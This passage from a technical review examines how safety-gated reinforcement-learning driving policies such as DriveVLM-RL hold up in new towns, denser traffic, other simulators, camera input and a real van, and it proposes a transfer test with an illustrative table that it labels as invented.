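| 5 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 6.77 km/h | 3.57 km/h |

DriveVLM-RL collided less often than VLM-RL in Town 1 but more often in the other three new towns. It also drove somewhat further. Dividing all collisions by all distance in the new towns gives about 1.6 collisions per kilometre for DriveVLM-RL and 1.4 for each of the others. DriveVLM-RL's impacts happened at less than half the speed of VLM-RL's, but its average speed was only 5% to 14% lower, which is too small a difference to explain the gentler impacts.

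DriveVLM-RL's low collision speeds in Town 2 did not carry over to Town 3, where it hit things at six times the speed. It still ranked first among the policies tested there.

Collisions also account for only a minority of the failures. If each collision ended one drive, about two-thirds of DriveVLM-RL's drives in the new towns failed without a collision, presumably because the car got stuck or left its lane. A gate that could only brake would not have prevented those failures.

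*Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from largely the same research group, repeated the test with the original policy and a version adapted to real cameras. Both succeeded on only 0% to 10% of routes in each new town. The researchers attribute the low success rates to training in a single town and suggest training in several. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it.

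### Denser traffic on familiar roads

Traffic density is a smaller change because the roads stay the same. Huang and colleagues also tested the policies in Town 2 with no other cars, with the 20 cars used in training, and with 40:

| Other cars | Success, VLM-RL | Success, DriveVLM-RL | Collisions per episode, VLM-RL | Collisions per episode, DriveVLM-RL | Speed at impact, VLM-RL | Speed at impact, DriveVLM-RL |
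|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 70% | 0 | 0 | none | none |
| 20 | 40% | 57% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 10.09 km/h | 1.75 km/h |
| 40 | 27% | 33% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 6.93 km/h | 2.28 km/h |

Doubling the number of cars multiplied VLM-RL's collisions by five and DriveVLM-RL's by 1.5. DriveVLM-RL also slowed down, from an average of 14.5 km/h to 10.7 km/h, and finished only a third of its routes. ChatScene-PPO did best on empty roads, with 90% success, and worst in dense traffic, with 20% success and 0.80 collisions per episode. With three training runs per policy, the difference in success between VLM-RL and DriveVLM-RL in dense traffic could easily be due to chance.

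Whether DriveVLM-RL's safety carries over depends on how safety is measured. Its speed at impact stayed low in denser traffic and in most of the new towns. It collided less often than VLM-RL in dense traffic but not in most new towns. It finished fewer trips in dense traffic and almost none on new roads.

### From a map of Tartu to CARLA

Moving a policy to a new simulator can change the roads, the other drivers, the car's response to commands and the traffic rules. For *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies in PufferDrive on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with 436 km of lanes, then tested them in CARLA and Waymax. They trained the policies through self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive all the moving vehicles.

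One of the networks, a Transformer, had the equivalent of 57 years of driving experience. It scored between 17 and 29 for driving on three CARLA benchmarks, while Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system that had trained on CARLA maps, scored between 92 and 99. The two collided with vehicles and pedestrians at broadly similar rates, and most of the gap in scores came from wrong turns, blocked cars and broken traffic rules.

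A policy can commit violations because the rules used to evaluate it differ from those used in training, as happened with red lights. In training, the policy lost points if the car touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also records a violation if the light turns red after the car has crossed the line but before it has fully entered the junction. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 violations and attributed about 84% to this mismatch. In the other 16%, the car avoided the training penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving around the stop line, which covered only the lane entering the junction.

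A low score can therefore reflect both a harmless difference in rules and a dangerous habit. Violations at stop signs, where the policy had no training reward for stopping, were also a mix of harmless and dangerous. Of the 117 violations, 62% occurred when the car had nobody to yield to, 24% occurred when it yielded but stopped in the wrong place, and the remaining 14% were dangerous.

Self-play can also produce driving conventions that only copies of the same policy share. In 63 tests on the Tartu map, two copies approached a junction on a collision course, one on the main road and one behind a stop line on a side road. They never collided, but in 59% of the tests the car on the main road gave way, whereas human drivers would expect it to go first. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the result in only one test, so the policy was probably not using them.

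In CARLA, this reliance on cooperation sometimes left cars stuck when the policy tried to pass a vehicle and met oncoming traffic, because both cars braked and then neither moved. Two of its 15 collisions with vehicles happened because it failed to yield at a four-way stop. In tests at pedestrian crossings in Tartu, it stopped for 39% of waiting pedestrians. It drove in front of pedestrians who were already crossing in 15% of cases.

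Another obstacle was that PufferDrive applies steering and acceleration directly, whereas CARLA simulates more complex vehicle dynamics. During training, Sisask and colleagues multiplied each vehicle's steering and acceleration commands by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Without this variation, the policies steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress. The variation made them usable, though far from good.

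The move to Waymax went better. On a measure that Gigaflow's developers designed, the Transformer scored 96.35% there, compared with 99.16% for Gigaflow. In 20% of the 56 failures the researchers examined, another vehicle appeared in front of the car or inside it, which no policy could be expected to handle.

### From a world of boxes to camera images

A policy trained on simple shapes must handle a different kind of input when it receives real images. To address this, Rowe and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to train a teacher that knows the exact position of every object. A second network then learned to drive from Gigapixel's pictures of boxes and strips by copying the teacher's plan in the situations its own driving led to.

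The image-processing part was retrained for real cameras using real photographs, each paired with a matching box picture. Training pushed the network to produce the same internal features and the same plan for both images in a pair, so the planner could stay frozen.

The main test used HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real street scenes from camera recordings. Rowe and colleagues compared their policy with DrivoR, which has the same design but learned by imitating human drivers:

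| HUGSIM difficulty | Driving score, DrivoR | Driving score, self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.3 | 67.4 |
| Medium | 34.6 | 51.9 |
| Hard | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| Extreme | 32.5 | 21.6 |
| All scenes | 35.7 | 38.5 |

The average speed at collision was 1.95 m/s for the self-play policy and 5.27 m/s for DrivoR. In the extreme scenes, where other vehicles try to cause crashes, DrivoR tended to drive fast and sometimes escaped, while the self-play policy gave way and often got stuck. As with DriveVLM-RL, lower collision speeds did not guarantee progress.

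The way the researchers adapted the network greatly affected its score. A simpler version that outputs a single plan averaged 33.2 with the full method, 18.5 when training no longer matched the internal features, and 15.8 when the planner was also free to change.

Self-play itself made a smaller difference. The simpler version scored 30.1 when only one car in each training scene was learning, about three points less than with self-play. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage from self-play. In its self-play version, the same policy controlled the ego vehicle and up to ten others. Four variants averaged between 92.24 and 93.11 over six closed-loop evaluations, comparable to training only the ego vehicle, although the self-play variants had twice as many training updates.

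*TerraZero* (2026) describes a policy trained only by self-play that outscored the specialised planners leading a closed-loop nuPlan benchmark. However, the policy may have already trained on the benchmark's roads. *TerraTransfer++* (2026), which uses the same simulator, trains on nuPlan's maps but not its recorded traffic. If the *TerraZero* policy did the same, the benchmark measured transfer to new traffic on familiar roads.

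### One set of weights on six benchmarks

Researchers often tune a separate version of a policy for each benchmark, which hides how poorly any one version transfers. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), the research group KE:SAI instead tested one camera-only policy on six benchmarks without changing its weights. It performed about as well as the best published policies trained under similar conditions. The policy learned by imitating people, without reinforcement learning, so the result isn't direct evidence about safety gates. Its training data also included scenes from nuPlan and the simulator AlpaSim, so not all of the benchmark conditions were new to it.

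The training recipe targets two shortcuts that can make a policy unsafe in new conditions. A policy that receives its own speed as input can learn to keep that speed, which is usually correct in recorded driving but makes it brake too late when the car ahead slows down. A policy that receives points along its route can learn to steer towards each point, even one that lies off the road.

KE:SAI therefore adds these inputs in stages. The network first learns to interpret images, then learns to drive with the car's speed as an input, and receives route points only at the end. Training still removes each of the three points with 91% probability. All three are missing in 0.91³, or about 75%, of the examples, so the policy still has to drive from the images.

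### Acting less randomly when uncertain

Another approach is to reduce SAC's bonus for varied actions when the policy's uncertainty is high, as Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026) do in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. This bonus can be dangerous in fog or near a hidden pedestrian.

The uncertainty measure combines noise in the observation with the spread of return estimates from several networks. The policy can explore when those networks give an action similar values, but it acts less randomly when the values differ, because the situation is then probably unfamiliar. The extra networks run only in training, so the finished car needs a single policy network.

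The policy trained in CARLA's Town 10 in heavy rain and fog at night. The researchers then tested it in Town 5 without further training and in Town 2 after adapting it to that town:

| Test | Success | Route completion | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 10 (training) | 91.2% | 94.1% | 0.000 |
| Town 5, no adaptation | 100% | 94.6% | 0.000 |
| Town 2, with adaptation | 85.0% | 84.1% | 0.005 |

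These results are much better than DriveVLM-RL's in new towns, but the routes and traffic were different, so the figures aren't comparable. The success rate was also higher in the new town, Town 5, than in the training town, which suggests that the Town 5 test was easier. The collision rate of zero means little unless we know how far the vehicle drove.

The uncertainty measure had a modest effect. In the comparison of system parts, removing the rule that reduces randomness raised the collision rate from 0.006 to 0.008 per km, and removing the extra networks raised it to 0.009. Reducing randomness also makes driving safer only if the policy's preferred action is safe. If the policy wrongly prefers to keep its speed near a hidden crossing, reducing randomness will make it do so more consistently.

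### From CARLA to a real van

Moving to a real vehicle changes both what the policy sees and how the vehicle responds. DriveVLM-RL's top-down picture comes from the simulator, and its steering and throttle commands suit a simulated car. Huang and colleagues dealt with these differences in four steps for a full-size Ford E-Transit van:

1. A network labels each part of the front camera image as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on. A geometric calculation then projects the labels onto a top-down picture, assuming that the road is flat.
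2. The policy outputs a desired curvature and speed, and a separate controller converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands for the particular vehicle.
3. The policy trains in CARLA for about a million steps with the new outputs and exact pictures. It then trains for another 500,000 steps with pictures made from the simulated camera.
4. Engineers calibrate the camera and controller on the real van, which takes about 30 minutes, and the policy drives without further training.

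Curvature is useful because the same steering angle turns different vehicles by different amounts. For a vehicle with wheelbase L, a turn of curvature κ requires a steering angle of

δ = arctan(Lκ).

For a turn with a radius of 10 metres, the curvature κ is 0.1 per metre. The CARLA car, with a wheelbase of 2.875 metres, needs a steering angle of about 16 degrees, and the van, with a wheelbase of 3.67 metres, needs about 20 degrees. If the van used the car's 16 degrees, it would run wide, with a turning radius of nearly 13 metres.

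Before using the van, the researchers measured in CARLA what each change cost:

| Version of DriveVLM-RL | Success | Collisions per episode | Distance per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57% | 0.20 | 187 m |
| New outputs, exact picture | 37% | 0.30 | 118 m |
| New outputs, picture from camera | 27% | 0.30 | 100 m |
| Original outputs, picture from camera, no retraining | 20% | 0.20 | 84 m |

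Of the adapted policy's 30 drives, eight succeeded, nine ended in a collision and 13 ended when the car ran a red light. That is about two more successes per 30 drives than the policy without retraining, but the adapted policy also collided more often. Speed at impact stayed below 2 km/h for the original policy and both versions with the new outputs. Low impact speed therefore carried over to the new camera and controls much better than success or obedience to traffic lights did.

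The camera picture was quite inaccurate. In 200 CARLA frames, the overlap between the projected and true road was 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match. For vehicles and pedestrians it was below 0.01, mainly because the projection placed them only approximately. The policy had to learn to drive with these errors.

Huang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the return in the real world. It subtracts terms for errors in image labelling, errors in control and remaining differences between simulated and real observations. The third term contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 2,500 at their discount factor of 0.98. In the detailed version, a difference δ between the two sets of observations can lower the limit by up to 5,000δ times the largest possible reward for one step. The largest possible return is only 50 times that reward, so a difference of 1% is enough to cancel it. The proof identifies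 which errors matter, but the limit is useful only if the observations are almost identical, and it covers return rather than collisions.

### What the gate did on real recordings

The detector that acted as DriveVLM-RL's gate in training never controlled the van. Huang and colleagues ran it alongside the policy only to see how it responded to real images. They also replayed recorded frames from three settings and compared the speeds the policy requested with the gate closed and open:

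| Recording | Frames with the gate open | Requested speed, gate closed | Requested speed, gate open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 0 of 163 (0%) | 33.7 km/h | none |
| Parked vehicle and cones | 11 of 59 (19%) | 32.9 km/h | 32.2 km/h |
| Stop sign and pedestrian | 30 of 65 (46%) | 32.4 km/h | 30.0 km/h |

The percentages show how often the gate fired, not how accurate it was. The researchers labeled the hazardous frames with the same type of object detector as the gate uses, so a pedestrian missed by both would not count as an error. The 0% for following a car is expected, because cars are not on the gate's published list of objects. Parked vehicles and cones are not on the list either, so a person or bicycle in view may have triggered the gate in the second recording, or the list for this test may have been longer.

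The choice of detector also affects how often the gate opens, even when the road and traffic stay the same. In the earlier simulator tests, Huang and colleagues compared three sizes of the same detector on identical frames. In one sequence, the gate opened in 33.8% of frames with the smallest detector, 45.8% with the medium one and 49.3% with the largest. The smallest missed a distant pedestrian and misclassified a fire hydrant as a person.

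With a pedestrian near the crossing in the recordings, the policy requested 30 km/h, only 2.4 km/h less than before. A safety layer limited the van to 15 km/h during the real drives, so both requests would have led to the same maximum speed. The replay shows that the policy responded slightly to the scene, but not that it would stop.

### Closed-loop trials at up to 15 km/h

The stronger evidence comes from trials in which the policy drove the van. On one day in December 2025, Huang and colleagues ran 20 trials in each of three situations in Madison, Wisconsin, using DriveVLM-RL and VLM-RL with the same camera and control system:

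| Situation | Successes in 20 trials, VLM-RL | Successes in 20 trials, DriveVLM-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 14 | 18 |
| Passing a static obstacle | 5 | 16 |
| Stop sign, with a pedestrian in some trials | 2 | 15 |

At the stop sign, the safety driver had to intervene in 16 trials with VLM-RL and four with DriveVLM-RL. This difference is too large to be explained by chance variation between trials. But only one policy was trained per method, so DriveVLM-RL's better result could come from its reward design or from luck in training.

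DriveVLM-RL succeeded in 49 of 60 trials (82%) on the van, compared with 27% of routes in the CARLA test of the adapted policy. The van had short, isolated tasks on fairly simple roads, while the simulated car faced dense traffic and traffic lights, so the higher success rate doesn't show that the real world was easier for DriveVLM-RL.

The safety layer limited speed and steering, and also acted as a gate that could apply the brakes if the camera failed, the van left its permitted area or an obstacle came too close. The results don't separate the policy's braking from the layer's, so they describe the safety of the complete system. They also don't include speed at impact, because the safety driver was there to prevent collisions.

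The speed limit matters because the policy's top-down picture covers at most about 20 metres of road ahead. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², a vehicle stops in 3.5 metres from 15 km/h but needs 23 metres from 50 km/h. Success at 15 km/h therefore gives little reason to expect success at ordinary city speeds.

### Steering that works only in a simulator

A policy can also learn manoeuvres that a real vehicle can't perform. Some simulators let the steering go from fully left to fully right within one time step, but real steering takes time to move. In *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026) cite earlier racing policies that exploited such reversals and then weaved from side to side on real hardware.

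To prevent this, they changed the reward. The policy receives 5T² at each step, where T is the throttle, from 0 to 1. It receives −2 instead if the steering command, which ranges from −1 to 1, goes from one extreme to the other between consecutive steps. As written, the rule applies only when the product of the two commands is exactly −1, so switching from 0.99 to −0.99, which gives about −0.98, isn't penalized. Limiting how fast the simulated steering can move would address the cause directly.

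The policy learned by driving against oncoming race cars, then controlled a one-tenth-scale car at a small intersection. At 1 m/s, it avoided a head-on collision in six of ten trials, while a conventional controller that plans a few steps ahead did so in one. When vehicles came from either side, the policy avoided a collision in only one more trial out of ten than the conventional controller. Sivashangaran and colleagues didn't train a version without the steering penalty, so the tests don't show how much the penalty helped.

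The same fault could affect a hazard gate. If a gate checks in the simulator that an instant swerve would avoid a pedestrian, it may let the car get too close before intervening. On the road, the steering would respond too slowly for the swerve to work.

### A transfer test for a policy and its gate

None of these studies put a policy and its gate through a series of separate, controlled changes. The comparison of stages in Sim2Real-AD comes closest, and engineers could extend it into a general test:

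1. Train about ten policies with different seeds in one setting, with the gate in place. Choose the gate's thresholds there, then freeze the policies and the gate.
2. Test them on new routes in the same setting to obtain a baseline.
3. Change one factor, repeat the test, and restore the original setting before changing the next.
4. Change all the factors together, because two changes that are harmless separately may cause crashes in combination.

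| Factor | Example of a change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | A new town | Traffic density, weather, vehicle |
| Traffic | Twice as many cars, or less cooperative drivers | Roads, weather, vehicle |
| Appearance | Fog, or a different way of drawing objects | Positions and movements |
| Vehicle | Weaker brakes or slower steering | Roads, traffic, appearance |
| Simulator | The same map and scenarios in another simulator | Gate thresholds and scoring rules |

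A new town also changes how often dangerous situations arise. The test should therefore include both ordinary traffic and planned hazards, such as a pedestrian who steps out when the car is two seconds away. The simulator should supply the hazard labels, because labels from the gate's own detector would leave out any hazards it missed.

Each policy should drive the same scenarios without the gate, with the normal gate, and with a gate that receives exact positions from the simulator. If fog causes crashes with the normal gate but not with the one that receives exact positions, detection is the problem. If the crashes happen with both, the cause is more likely the gate's response or the policy's driving.

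The report should give detection, collisions, severity and progress in separate columns. Speed at impact should be an average over actual collisions only, with their number beside it. With invented results, the report might look like this:

| Condition | Hazards detected | Collisions per 100 km | Speed at impact | Routes finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town | 96% | 2 | 8 km/h | 90% |
| New town | 95% | 6 | 8 km/h | 45% |
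| Fog | 70% | 7 | 19 km/h | 88% |
| Weaker brakes | 96% | 5 | 15 km/h | 89% |

The collision rate is at least twice the baseline in the new town, in fog and with weaker brakes, but retraining the policy would be the obvious remedy only in the new town. There, the gate still detects hazards but the policy drives much worse, so the policy probably needs training on more roads. In fog, the detector needs improvement. With weaker brakes, the gate detects the same hazards but acts too late, so engineers should recalculate its braking distance.

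A test on a real vehicle can follow the same order, with soft dummies in place of pedestrians and speed as an added factor. Engineers might start at 15 km/h and move to 20 km/h only after the results hold. Whenever the safety driver takes over, the engineers can continue the drive in simulation from the recorded position and speed to estimate whether the car would have crashed, and how hard.
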